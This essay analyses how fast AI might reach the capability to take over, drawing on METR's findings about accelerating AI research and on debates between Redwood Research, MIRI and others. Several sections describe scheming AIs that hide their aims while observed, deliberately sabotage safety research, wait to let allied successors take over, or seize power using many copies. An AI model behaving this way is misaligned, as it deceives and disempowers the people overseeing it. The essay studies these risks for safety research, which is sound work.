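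The sweet spot begins when AI becomes useful enough for safety work and ends at the takeover threshold. A higher threshold makes it wider, as do better precautions, which AI can help to build. The sweet spot may not exist, because AI could become able to take over before it can help much with safety. Carlsmith calls the range above the threshold the "spicy zone", where AI can disempower humanity and people rely on it choosing not to.

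Even a wide sweet spot can be brief, because its duration is its width divided by the speed of AI progress. Suppose AI would take six years to cross it at today's pace. If progress becomes twelve times as fast, AI would cross it in six months. A higher threshold that doubled the width would give people twelve years at today's pace, but only one year at the faster pace.

Suppose also that one round of safety work, in which researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour, find the cause and test a fix, takes three months. Six years would allow 24 rounds, and six months would allow two. AI would have to shorten each round to about a week to fit all 24 into six months. That might be possible for experiments on software, but a law that took two years to pass would come too late.

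Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects something between these two cases. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said AI might make four or five years of progress in one year once it had automated AI research. At that pace, the six-year range would last 14 to 18 months.

Carlsmith worries that AI may become good at speeding up AI research well before it becomes good at making AI safe, which would leave even less time for useful safety work. If that work could begin only halfway through the range, three years would remain in the slow case and three months in the fast one.

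He sees some reason to save any slowdown for the sweet spot, when AI can make use of the extra time. But he doubts that an earlier pause would use up people's restraint, since it might give them practice and make a later pause easier. He also thinks people are right to distrust a plan to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment.

### A long silence

Greenblatt makes the main objection to relying on this period. It concerns scheming AIs, which behave well while observed so that they can gain power later. Suppose schemers above some capability level X can reliably hide their aims, and AIs acting together can take over at a much higher level Y. Suppose also that the schemers are allied, so each is willing to wait and let a later one take over.

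Researchers could then catch and study schemers only below X, but their methods for preventing scheming would have to work on AI at Y. The schemers they caught might be a poor guide, because an AI that hides its aims badly may differ in important ways from one that hides them well. Just below X, researchers would also miss many schemers. If a remedy seemed to work there, they might not know whether it had stopped the AI from scheming or only made it better at hiding.

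A higher takeover threshold would not solve this problem. Raising Y gives people more time, but all of it comes after X, when schemers can already hide. Methods tested below X would also have to work on AI even further from the AI they were tested on. If AI passed X one sixth of the way through the range in the earlier example, people would have one year with honest warnings and then five years without them. In the fast case, they would have one month with them and then five months without.

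AI might not help much with safety during the silence either. Carlsmith fears that power-seeking AIs would deliberately do bad safety research while doing good work on other tasks, and that people might be unable to tell. Such AIs could waste most of the sweet spot even if they were unable to take over.

Greenblatt considers his example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible, and he thinks there could be serious trouble even if only some of its assumptions held. He gave it in reply to a more hopeful picture, in which each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. In that picture, people would probably notice a growing tendency to deceive long before any model could take over. But they might not notice it if the models' ability to hide it grew at the same time.

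### What could break the silence

Some schemers might act too early. An AI that expects its developers to replace it with one with different aims gains little by waiting. It might try to escape or seize power even with a small chance of success, and if people caught it, they would learn something about AI above X. Developers have already caught AI agents deceiving people, though not in attempts to take over the world.

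AIs with different aims might also expose each other, as Drexler hopes, or confess in exchange for something they want. Greenblatt suggests training some schemers that don't share goals with each other, because they would be more likely to take risks or accept such deals.

However, models from one company may have more in common than their developers intend. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt says Google DeepMind investigated why its models kept lamenting their failures and traced the cause to data used to prepare them for later training. Even after the developers removed every example that looked like depression, models trained on the remaining data still became depressed. Companies often train new models on data from older ones, so a tendency to scheme might persist in the same way.

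Reliable methods for finding an AI's aims in its internal workings would help more directly, because a scheming AI would have to be much more capable to hide its aims. That would raise X, perhaps as far as Y.

Greenblatt also proposes crossing the gap in small steps, through *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers (IDSS)*. Researchers would begin with AIs barely capable of scheming, which by then would be cheap to train. They would deliberately make scheming likely, repeatedly catch the schemers, and use them to improve their detection methods. They would then repeat this with progressively more capable AIs until they reached the most capable ones.

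The proposal could fail if researchers never learned to catch even weak schemers, or if AI's abilities jumped so far in one step that the old methods stopped working. Greenblatt thinks the most likely difficulty is that the methods would get a little worse at each step, because more capable schemers are harder to catch and more expensive to experiment on. He thinks researchers would have a decent chance of seeing substantial warning signs if the proposal failed.

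If crossing the gap took twenty small steps, researchers would have about three and a half months for each step if the crossing lasted six years, and nine days if it lasted six months. AI could do much of the work, and experiments on weaker models would become cheaper as better models appeared. But with nine days per step, researchers would have very little time to find out that a method had stopped working.

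### When a slow takeoff helps

If the threshold for takeover is high, a slow takeoff helps most when people can keep learning from AI until it is close to being able to take over. They could do so because X is not far below Y, because some schemers act too early, or because researchers extend their methods step by step. People also have to spend the time on safety, using AI whose work they can check. Each extra year then allows more experiments and better precautions, and the precautions may raise the threshold further.

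If none of this happens, a slow takeoff may only make people complacent. Years without trouble are reassuring only if a scheming AI would probably have caused some. Suppose people think their AIs are equally likely to be scheming or aligned, and five years pass without an incident. If scheming AIs had a 50% chance of causing an incident in that time, the probability that the AIs are scheming falls from 50% to 33%. If they had only a 5% chance, the probability falls to 49%. In both cases, people have had the same five years to get used to relying on AI.

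Incidents can also become rarer while the danger remains. In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, companies train their models against every kind of cheating they discover. The models learn partly to behave better and partly to cheat where nobody will notice, so cheating becomes rarer but more serious. The United States and China both know they have not solved the underlying problem, but neither wants to fall behind. They carry on until "a really late regime", when AI is able to take over and does.

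## The view that takeover-capable AI will appear early

Some researchers think AI will be able to take over once it is about as good as human experts, or soon afterwards. Such an AI might have no skill that the best people lack, but there would be many copies of it, they would work faster than people, and they might cooperate better.

### A million experts

A company that has trained one expert AI can run as many copies as its computers allow. GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers, points out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The same would be true of other skills. Suppose fifty hackers need a month to break into a well-defended bank. A million copies of an AI as good as those hackers could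 attempt 20,000 such break-ins at once.

The copies could also be fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a researcher whose work AI speeds up tenfold to someone in a "time warp bubble" who gets ten days for every day outside. This speedup helps more than nine extra colleagues would, because a team of ten has to divide up the work and keep everyone informed. An AI with the same speedup would have ten months to plan while a government spent one month deciding what to do.

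Copies of one AI model would probably share most of their aims from the start, whereas human plotters have to find each other, agree on an aim and watch for informers. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, treats coordination between AI agents as an ability separate from skills such as coding and mathematics. He thinks companies could outgrow their present size limits once coordination passes a certain level. Most benchmarks do not yet measure this ability. If a takeover also depends on it, AI could become capable of one without any jump in the scores that people watch.

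Copies also share their faults, so if one misunderstands how a power grid works, they all do. Narayanan expects research to lose variety as everyone comes to rely on the same few models. A million experts who exist only on computers cannot repair a power line, so Lee's doubts about robots still apply. The case for a low threshold is strongest if an AI could take over by controlling computers, money and the people who do the physical work.

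Expert-level AI might also build the AI that takes over. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that today's AI is very uneven. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, but it can't edit his videos. He expects AI to become especially good at AI research, because researchers can measure their results, for example by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He thinks AI could improve as much in the year after such an AI appears as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

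In that case, AI would cross the takeover threshold soon after reaching expert level in one field, even if the threshold were well above human ability. Most of the recent evidence is about this possibility, and much less is about whether expert-level AI could take over by itself.

### Takeover before economic change

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, argued that people who want to reduce AI risk should care most about the point of no return, after which they can no longer change the outcome. That point might come before world output grows unusually fast.

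The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes this point from a visible takeover, when AIs are clearly in charge, and from the moment when people stop playing a real part in AI research. Months could pass between these events. An AI that had secured its position might keep doing its ordinary work, and economic statistics would look much the same.

Economic growth could lag far behind AI's abilities even if nothing went wrong. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years. They find 4–5% much more reasonable, a rate at which output doubles every 14 to 18 years.

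This makes Christiano's 2018 definition of a slow takeoff, which is the standard one, a poor warning sign of takeover. If AI took over while the economy was growing at 4%, neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling of economic output in his definition would have started, so nobody could yet say whether the takeoff was slow or fast.

The lack of economic disruption from AI is still some evidence against an early takeover, because it may mean that AI is less useful outside tests than its scores suggest. Imas attributes this lack of disruption partly to the fact that a single agent, however skilled, does not transform an organisation. If AIs still cooperate badly, they would probably also be bad at taking over. But this evidence could go out of date quickly, since a developer might get AIs to coordinate better inside its own company long before other businesses use the improved systems.

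### Christiano's forecast

In November 2026 Christiano told Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

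He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. He cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also cited new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. He says his main short-term worry is that this automation will rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

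The one-in-three figure applies only if developers do not slow down, whereas the 10% also covers the possibility that they do. Dividing 10% by one third gives 30%, but this is therefore not the chance that superintelligence, once built, would take over.

Christiano is forecasting AI far above expert level, so someone could accept his dates and still believe that takeover requires very high capability. He does reject the argument that AI can't reach that threshold because it lacks experience of the world. He thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that people could not compete with. He wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their models from being stolen.

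### METR's measurements at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, published the most detailed evidence on the speed of AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace.

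The public part of this estimate is based on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scores began to rise faster around October 2025. Progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

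Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, notes that the missing material includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

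The remaining data allow more than one reading. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that they also fit a single jump with Mythos, a large Anthropic model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could suggest a jump and no other change, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Even on dprkay's reading, progress has accelerated considerably.

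Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it had said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. This is only partial confirmation, because METR and Anthropic used much of the same information.

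The index provides little evidence about where the takeover threshold lies, because it covers mostly tasks with clear answers. A takeover would require deceiving people, keeping a plan secret and coping with opponents who fight back. An AI could double its rate of improvement on benchmarks and still be far from able to take over. But wherever the threshold is, AI will probably reach it sooner than people expected before the study.

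### How much faster the researchers work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. AI improves because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

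Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in a simple model where the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

The company then needs four to nine times as much labour to make discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Cotra very tentatively estimates about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

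In July, Kwa (2026) had made a more cautious estimate based on the amount of code that Anthropic's staff were adding per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. His estimate is a minimum and covers an earlier period than Cotra's, so the two do not conflict.

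Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development AI does without close direction. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as a public measure of progress. Based on ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026. The GovAI paper reports that the share was 1% five months earlier, and describes the work as done with only high-level supervision.

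Narayanan warns against reading an intelligence explosion into these numbers. Delegating a task to AI is different from automating the whole process around it, and in Anthropic's data, the highest level of automation was still at 0%. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, which will limit the pace even when AI does every task that anyone can define. Many software teams already have AI write almost all their code, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much better their products have become for users.

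METR's finding partly answers this objection, because it concerns the models themselves and not only how much work AI does. If METR is right, delegation has already led to faster progress, although progress may not keep accelerating.

The 26% also has some bearing on the threshold, which depends on people's defences as well as on AI's abilities. An AI that wanted to give its successors its own aims would have to get past the people who direct their development. Narayanan thinks people must keep this role to stay in control. If AI did all the research, with little or no human oversight, a less capable AI might be able to take over.

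### New forecasts for 2027

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's forecasts had barely changed. METR's study then changed them a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the study to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That estimate put the world five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

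They used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define this as an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
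| Extend Anthropic's figures on automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Rerun their earlier model, keeping only cases with the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work better than top experts will arrive before 2028.

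The close agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because they rely heavily on data from one company and several use the judgements of its employees or models. The earlier model had also just failed to predict the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues discarded the runs that did not match the speed-up, but they have no firm explanation for why the model was wrong. On the other hand, the first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their estimates could be too slow.

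If AI needs only expert-level ability to take over, AI that outperforms experts at all white-collar work would be close to that threshold or past it. If the threshold is much higher, the arrival date of an automated AI researcher still matters because of the more capable AI it would build. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align such a researcher, and they think using a misaligned one to improve AI would put people in an extremely bad position.

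### Whether the acceleration will continue

An acceleration can fade once people have used up the easy gains. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, even without more computing power. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the GovAI paper treats such an explosion as far from certain. Limited computing power, diminishing returns, long training runs or work that is hard to automate could prevent it.

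Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that each further step in AI takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace of progress.

As a simplified example, suppose a 10-point gain in AI's ability leads, through better research, to a further gain of 2 points, then 0.4, and so on. Growth would stop after a total gain of 12.5 points. If every gain produced another at least as large, growth would continue until something else limited it. Naam estimates that the present effect is a tenth to a fifth as strong as that would require.

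Naam wrote before METR's study, and part of his argument was that there were no signs of acceleration. That part no longer holds up. But the pace of progress can double without feedback causing it, so his estimate of the feedback could still be right.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure that extra labour will keep helping, because researchers may run short of computing power for their experiments. The doubling of progress rules out the most pessimistic versions of this worry, but the shortage could come later. He therefore considers METR's study strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence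 that an explosion will follow.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the chance of a self-sustaining intelligence explosion close to even. It occurred in 49% of runs when he ran his model many times with different plausible values. In the model, an explosion requires fast enough progress in both capability, meaning how many kinds of research task AI can do, and efficiency, meaning how little computing power it needs for tasks it has already learned. Capability is probably improving fast enough, but efficiency is borderline. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from the rate of efficiency progress, which better data from leading companies would help to estimate.

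Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree on the same question. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil says they differ mainly in how strongly they believe that better software could bring something like ten years of progress in six months, with computing power and data held fixed. He thinks there is too little evidence to be confident of that. His median date for full automation is 2040.

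For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Both think the situation is serious enough to need a plan and that the gap between 20% and 50% is not huge.

Weak feedback would not by itself rule out an early takeover. If the threshold for takeover is at expert level, AI could reach it through steady progress, without an intelligence explosion. Naam's argument is much more reassuring if the threshold is high, because AI would then have to improve much further after matching human experts.

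### The time left to respond

Suppose that when the first clear warning shot comes, AI would need another 18 months of progress at the old pace to be capable of takeover. If progress were twice as fast, people would have 39 weeks before AI could take over. They would have 26 weeks if it were three times as fast, and about eight weeks if it were ten times as fast.

METR's investigation took 11 weeks. If a government needed as long to investigate and then another 26 weeks to pass and enforce an order, it would take 37 weeks to respond. It would finish with two weeks to spare if AI progressed at twice the old pace, but 11 weeks too late at three times the pace. At ten times the pace, AI would be able to take over before the investigation was finished. These figures assume a steady pace, so there would be even less time if progress kept accelerating.

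A fast takeoff therefore leaves almost no warning period if the threshold is low. A slow one leaves a short period, and the outcome depends on how quickly people respond, unless, as some writers believe, they could not use the time. Preparation could make a large difference. If the government had an order ready and could enforce it in four weeks, the whole response would take 15 weeks, which would be in time even at three times the old pace. Placing auditors inside the companies in advance, as the GovAI paper proposes, could also shorten the investigation.

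The paper also suggests a speed limit on the growth of AI's capabilities. In this example, holding progress to twice the old pace instead of three times would give people 13 more weeks.

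## The view that takeoff speed does not change the outcome

Some people who expect AI to become powerful enough to take over think takeoff speed makes little difference. Smith thinks steady progress will bring superhuman AI within a few years even without an intelligence explosion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, however gradually it arrived. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, because Smith's is about when superhuman AI will arrive and MIRI's is about what would happen afterward.

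### Superhuman AI without an explosion

Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon start improving itself and whether developers should slow down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right debate, because even AI that keeps improving at a steady pace will be superhuman in a few years.

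Recent history gives his view some support. He quotes Patel's observation that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to about October 2025, so most of that period came before the acceleration.

But steady progress may become harder to pay for, as Naam has argued. Smith reports that Imas and another economist, Luis Garicano, also found rising costs in data on research spending. They take this as evidence against an explosion. It is also a problem for Smith's view, because the steady pace will last only as long as companies can keep spending more.

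Even if Smith is right, a few years would give governments much more time to respond than a few months. He gives good reason not to relax if there is no explosion, but he has not shown that an explosion would leave the outcome unchanged.

### MIRI's argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call an extremely fast takeoff "decently likely" but say their case does not depend on one. They assume only that AI will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people.

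MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives reasons to expect AI to pass human ability. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can add computing power to an AI far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain. In Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Critics replied that Go is unusual, and that AI took years to cross the human range in chess and programming. This step of MIRI's argument does not depend on who is right, because AI passes human ability in both cases.

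The next step in the argument is that AI will have the wrong aims. Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour they can observe, but they cannot choose or check the aims behind it. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to good food but now leads them to junk food. A superhuman AI with the wrong aims would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off or changing it.

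Finally, developers must align an AI while it is too weak to kill them, before they can see whether the alignment will hold once the AI is strong enough to do so. If it does not hold, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. MIRI calls this the "first critical try".

These steps do not depend on how long AI spends below the takeover threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility of a fast takeoff still matters because people may have to act early. In a nuclear reactor, a little more uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away, by raising the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces from just below one to just above it.

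They suspect that intelligence has similar thresholds, since a human brain resembles a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. They write that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to go the rest of the way. Nobody knows how far today's AI is from a threshold in intelligence.

### One try, however slow

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for Asterisk, Collier does not believe the argument works without a fast takeoff. She argues that if AI improves continuously, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right, because they can learn from systems fairly similar to the dangerous one. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there.

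Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the book's takeover story deliberately features AI that cannot improve itself much until people have already lost. He compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers detect late. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a lot about flying them, but they get only one chance to deflect it. He thinks current alignment research is relevant but insufficient. Collier later withdrew her strongest wording, though she still thinks the book's story makes sense only if the first AGI is radically different from earlier AI.

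Yudkowsky gave his own version in a discussion of *The Problem*, imagining a dragon raised in a city. However much the owners learn from the harmless baby, they can't find out whether those lessons apply to the adult until it can burn the city down. That is still true if the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day, or if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, agrees that nobody can remove all the risk from this step. But Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that the lessons will probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. To show that alignment methods will fail at the threshold, one has to say what changes there and why it would break them.

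Shlegeris accepts that scheming would be one such reason, because a schemer's good behaviour below the threshold is weak evidence of how it would behave above it. But he sees no particular reason why methods that had prevented scheming in weaker AI should stop working just when AI becomes able to take over.

Yudkowsky answers that many things will change at about the same time. Suppose there are two dozen relevant changes, and that people see early signs of twelve and correctly imagine six more. That leaves six that nobody has prepared for.

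The value of extra time then depends on how deadly those six are. If each has an independent 10% chance of being fatal, people have a 53% chance of surviving all six. If a slower takeoff gave people time to find three of them, that chance would rise to 73%. If each has a 90% chance of being fatal, the same extra time would raise the chance of survival only from one in a million to one in a thousand. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires something like the second case, and the dragon example doesn't show which case we are in.

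Other participants thought more time would help a lot. One guessed that three years with AI of roughly human ability, before anyone had superintelligence, would make takeover about three times less likely. A defender of MIRI replied that people who make such guesses claim to know too much about what those years would be like.

The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the risk of takeover between 1% and 40%. He asks how anyone can be so confident that all the work people might do will fail to prevent it, including work done with AI's help and in time gained by controlling or bargaining with misaligned AI. Another commenter asks why anyone should be confident that this work will succeed. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the risk is small, but takeoff speed can matter even without confidence in success, as long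 as the extra work has a reasonable chance of preventing a takeover.

Harms accepts that a long, slow period with weaker AI would probably make people better at alignment, and he favours policies that slow AI down. But he thinks people are unlikely to have enough time.

### Problems that more time would not reveal

Davidson has argued about takeoff speed with an alignment researcher who says he doesn't care about it. The researcher reasons that people fix the problems they can see, so the dangerous ones are those nobody notices, and trying things out for longer will not reveal them.

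His example is a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 stars. Its single hose blows hot air out of the window, so warm air from outside leaks into the rest of the house to replace it. He found no customer review that mentioned this. He fears that an AI trained to please people would similarly learn to make things look good, and would be much better at it than any manufacturer.

Other people who looked into the air conditioner found the story less clear. Experts had noticed the leak, and the official American efficiency rating takes it into account. But the rating gives 80% of the weight to a test in which the air outside is only 1.6°C warmer than the air inside, so it probably understates the problem.

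Davidson thinks time with powerful AI short of AGI would let researchers test solutions to alignment problems, demonstrate the problems to persuade others to work on them, and use the AI itself for alignment research. The researcher replied that demonstrations and tests work only for problems people can detect. He expects AI to become good at alignment research at about the same time as it becomes good at AI research in general, and by then the explosion will have begun.

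Davidson answered that AI that did half of both kinds of research could already help with alignment before the explosion, although it would also bring the explosion closer. A leading developer could use its AI mainly for alignment. He also pointed out that problems vary in how hard they are to find. Researchers who attack their own system for a few weeks may miss a fault they would find given months or years.

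They also disagree about how likely it is that no fatal problem would stay hidden whatever people tried. Davidson needs only some probability of this, while the researcher thinks it would take a miracle. As a simple model, suppose people survive only if they fix every problem they are able to find and no undiscoverable one is fatal:

chance of survival = chance of fixing the discoverable problems in time × chance that no undiscoverable problem is fatal

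Suppose a slow takeoff raises the first chance from 10% to 90%. If the second is 50%, the chance of survival rises from 5% to 45%. If the second is 1%, the chance of survival rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, so the speed of takeoff hardly matters.

The researcher hopes for mathematical tools that would let people understand an AI from the inside, and more years would help to develop them. But he thinks researchers can learn almost as much for this purpose from other goal-directed systems that already exist as from more advanced AI, so a year before takeoff is about as useful as a year during it. He therefore thinks that timelines matter but takeoff speed does not.

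### Handing the work to AI

In an exchange with someone at MIRI, Greenblatt imagined an AI company whose AIs are slightly better than the top human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other work done on computers. The AIs are aligned well enough to try hard when nobody can check their work. The company hands research over to them and tells them to spend 20% of their resources on making future AI safe and 80% on making it more capable.

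He estimated, with very wide error bars, that these AIs would do about 3 million years of human work per year, equivalent to 60,000 researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person. A fifth of them, or 12,000, would work on safety. In two months they would do what roughly 10,000 top experts could do in eight years, and in six months what those experts could do in 25.

The AIs would also improve during this time. If they became five times as productive and stayed aligned, another two months would add roughly 40 more years of work from the same 10,000 experts. Greenblatt concludes that things would probably go well from there. Someone who expected failure would have to think that takeoff is very fast or alignment is very difficult. He allows that failure is also possible if alignment research depends heavily on computing power, because the AIs would have little of it for each year of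 work, though they could still do a lot of purely theoretical research.

If alignment needed another ten years of work from 10,000 experts, these AIs could do it in about ten weeks. A two-week takeoff would give them time for only two years of that work. If alignment needed a thousand years of work, neither a two-week takeoff nor a six-month one would be nearly long enough.

The person from MIRI objected that Greenblatt, by starting with aligned AIs, had assumed the hard part was already solved. Methods that work on today's models might fail on AI that can do open-ended research by itself, and such AI might already be dangerous. He also expected AI to help capability research more than safety research. He worried that people had lost many of their technical ways of changing course, and that more capable AI would not restore them "regardless of the pace of progress".

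Greenblatt agreed that the AIs might not be aligned, and guessed that AIs at this level would have about a 40% chance of scheming if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. But if the two of them disagree mainly about whether people can align AI of roughly human ability, MIRI's claim that nobody can align superintelligence is no longer the central issue. People would only need to align the first AIs they hand the work to, and those AIs would do the rest of the work if they had time.

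### Why slower could be worse

Some people worry that a slow takeoff could make matters worse. According to an argument from 2020, people examine a new technology carefully when it has an obvious point of no return. Before the first nuclear test, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Others later checked whether the particle collider at CERN could destroy the world. Neither group found a realistic danger, and both projects went ahead.

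In a slow takeoff, each new model is only a little more capable than the last. Since the last one caused no disaster, developers may see no reason to investigate the new one specially. By the time AI is dangerous, the economy may depend on it and people may have stopped checking its work, just as they rarely check a calculator's answers by hand.

Small risks can also add up. If AI reaches the threshold in 100 small steps and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 63%. One large step with a 50% risk would be safer. But the result depends on the numbers chosen, and small steps give people a chance to learn. If learning made each step 5% less risky than the one before, the total risk would fall to about 18%.

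Two cases from physics are also weak evidence of how people would treat a sudden danger from AI, especially as nobody knows whether either project would have stopped if the answer had been less clear. The person who made the argument still thought a slow takeoff was safer overall, and concluded only that its advantages depend on competent institutions or luck.

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) describes another way that going slowly might fail. It generously assumes that takeoff is smooth, the early AIs are fairly kind, defences stop attempts at a sudden takeover, and the AIs agree to leave Earth alone. It also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment.

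Digital minds are easy to copy and change. Eventually some of them will put growth ahead of everything else, and they will gain more resources and descendants than the rest. The others can be generous while there is unused matter in the solar system. Once it runs out, they will be competing with AIs that are not generous, and most humans will die within perhaps 10 to 80 years of the takeoff.

The essay makes this claim without much confidence, and accepts that AIs which still cared about people could prevent that outcome by agreeing on a permanent safeguard. They would have to do so early, because a delay of one year could give fast-running AIs the equivalent of centuries to change. If the essay is right, a smooth takeoff without that safeguard ends the same way as a violent one, but later.

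### When speed makes no difference

Suppose AI will certainly become able to take over, and takeoff could last anywhere from three months to ten years. Speed makes no difference to the outcome if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the same for a three-month takeoff as for a ten-year one.

The chance would be close to zero in both cases if there were at least one fatal problem that neither people nor any AI they could trust could solve in ten years. MIRI argues, roughly, that this is our situation. The chance would be close to 100% in both cases if the methods people had before takeoff kept working above the threshold and AI was never misused. The chances would also be equal if people used ten years no better than three months, or if the benefits of extra time happened to cancel out the added risks.

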